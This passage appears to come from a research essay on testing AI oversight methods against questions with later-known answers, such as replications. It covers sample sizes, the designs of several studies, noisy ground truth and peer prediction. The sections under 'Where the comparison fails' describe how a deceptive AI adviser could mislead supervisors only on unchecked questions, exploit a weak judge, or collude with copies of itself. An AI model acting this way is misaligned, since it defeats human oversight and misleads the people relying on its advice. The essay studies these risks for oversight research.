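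Before the results arrive, the organisers should also name the forecaster they expect to be strongest. If they pick the top scorer afterwards, luck will make the gap look wider than it is.

The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.200, a simple statistical model had 0.178, and people who saw the model's recommendation had 0.173. Seeing the recommendation therefore recovered 123% of the gap between people working alone and the model. But the differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the share could equally have been far lower. Organisers should report the three scores, with margins of error, next to any percentage.

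### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose people alone classify 60% of claims correctly and an adviser raises this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about this many judgements in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

A slightly more exact formula gives 152, but the judgements have to be independent, which is the hard part. If each person judges ten claims and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the group needs 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 290 from 29 people.

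Comparing Brier scores takes more forecasts. A forecaster who always says 70% or 30%, and is right at that rate, has a squared error of 0.09 or 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Telling a score of 0.24 from one of 0.20 therefore takes about 330 independent forecasts per group. Showing that the assisted group at 0.20 is worse than the best forecaster at 0.18 takes about 1,300 per group. Comparing the groups on the same claims would reduce both figures, because some of the variation comes from the claims.

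| Study | Size of the groups | Targets | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 people per task, 100 answers each | 100 questions per condition | Public answer key |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Roughly 280 to 425 people, 6 forecasts each | 6 | Future results |
| Liu and colleagues | 180 alone, 354 with Claude, 10 answers each | 54 questions | Known answers and some forecasts |
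| Carro and colleagues | About 80 to 90 for each main comparison | 100 pairs of statements | Key written by the researchers |

The number of targets matters as much as the number of people. Having 300 people judge the same six events gives plenty of evidence about those events but very little about the next six. The 400 assisted answers per task in the sandwiching trial came from four people, so they can't show how most people would do. Liu and colleagues have enough people and enough targets, but most of their questions have public answers.

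The worked design needs about 150 claims, with a different person judging each claim in each group. That would use almost all of SCORE's 164 replicated papers, which took hundreds of researchers several years to replicate. An oversight researcher can't afford to commission such a set, so they would have to persuade a replication project to share its results before publication. Registered economics experiments, which Vivalt used to test models alone, are another possible source of claims.

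### Where the comparison fails

#### Contestants don't try to deceive the scorer

An AI system pursuing a particular outcome can gain by giving a wrong answer that its supervisor accepts. None of the contests had to deal with entrants like that. A CASP team, for example, can win only by being right. Blind scoring still offers some protection, because an adviser can change a person's forecast but not the replication result. An experiment can therefore measure the damage a misleading adviser does.

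However, an adviser told to mislead may behave differently from one with its own reasons to do so. Carro and colleagues note earlier work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge. Tests that use an instructed adviser without that training probably understate the danger. A strategic AI might also behave well throughout the test by giving honest advice whenever a result was due and misleading people only on questions that nobody would check. Random checking deters this only if every question has some chance of being checked and the AI can't tell which ones the organisers will pick.

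A good record would make that strategy more effective. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who received the correct answer after each conversation relied on a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. A helpful record also increased reliance on AI advisers more than on human advisers.

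#### Results are noisy

The results used to score judgements can be wrong. A replication can fail because it was too small, and a crystal structure can contain errors. If one result in ten is wrong at random, a group that judges 60% of claims correctly will appear to score 58%, and a group at 75% will appear to score 70%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the number of judgements needed to detect it rises from about 150 to about 250 per group.

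Random errors make every group look worse without favouring any of them, but predictable errors can favour one group. An AI that can spot which replications have too few participants will get credit for predicting their failure, even if the original claims are true. The assisted group may then look better at judging claims when it has only become better at judging replications. Organisers can reduce this problem by accepting only replications large enough to detect an effect half the size of the original, as the social science project did.

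#### Results are slow

Schoenegger and colleagues waited about five weeks for their answers, and SCORE's forecasters waited years. A model tested on SCORE's timetable would be long out of date by the time it was scored. Sealed results solve this problem for evaluation because a model can be scored a day after the deadline, but few are available. They are of little use for training, where a developer needs a very large number of scored answers quickly.

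Delay also affects the people in the experiment. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, so people had not learned which one to trust. Liu and colleagues found that people learned somewhat even without that feedback. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, especially among people who had caught it arguing for something they were sure was false. People can apparently detect a bad adviser when they know some of the answers themselves, but real supervisors may not know any.

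An organiser could have people practise on older claims with known results before they judge the sealed ones. Bowman and colleagues suggested something similar, in which people practise on a different task from the one that counts. This practice would show whether people can learn to recognise a misleading adviser and then do so without feedback, which is closer to a real supervisor's situation than having every answer marked.

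#### Some questions never get an answer

No replication will test a moral judgement or a claim about what would have happened if a company had not released a model. One approach is to score people's answers against one another. Replication Markets did this while waiting for replication results, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) applies a related idea, peer prediction, to AI.

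Their example is a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, because one circumference is three times the other, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can also guess that most others will say three, while a person who believes the answer is three is unlikely to guess that someone else will say four. An organiser who knows no geometry can therefore look for the person who predicts other people's answers better than other people predict that person's. This works even when the official answer key is wrong, as it was when the puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam.

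The mathematical guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone answers honestly, starts from the same beliefs and reasons perfectly. An AI system might lie, and several copies of one model could agree on a false answer and predict each other perfectly. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group to make collusion harder, but consider this a rule of thumb rather than a solution.

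The alternative is to test an oversight method on questions whose answers become known and assume that it works as well on the others. That assumption is reasonable for an adviser that makes honest mistakes, if the two sets of questions are similar. It is much weaker for a deceptive adviser, which has the most to gain by behaving differently on questions whose answers will never be known.
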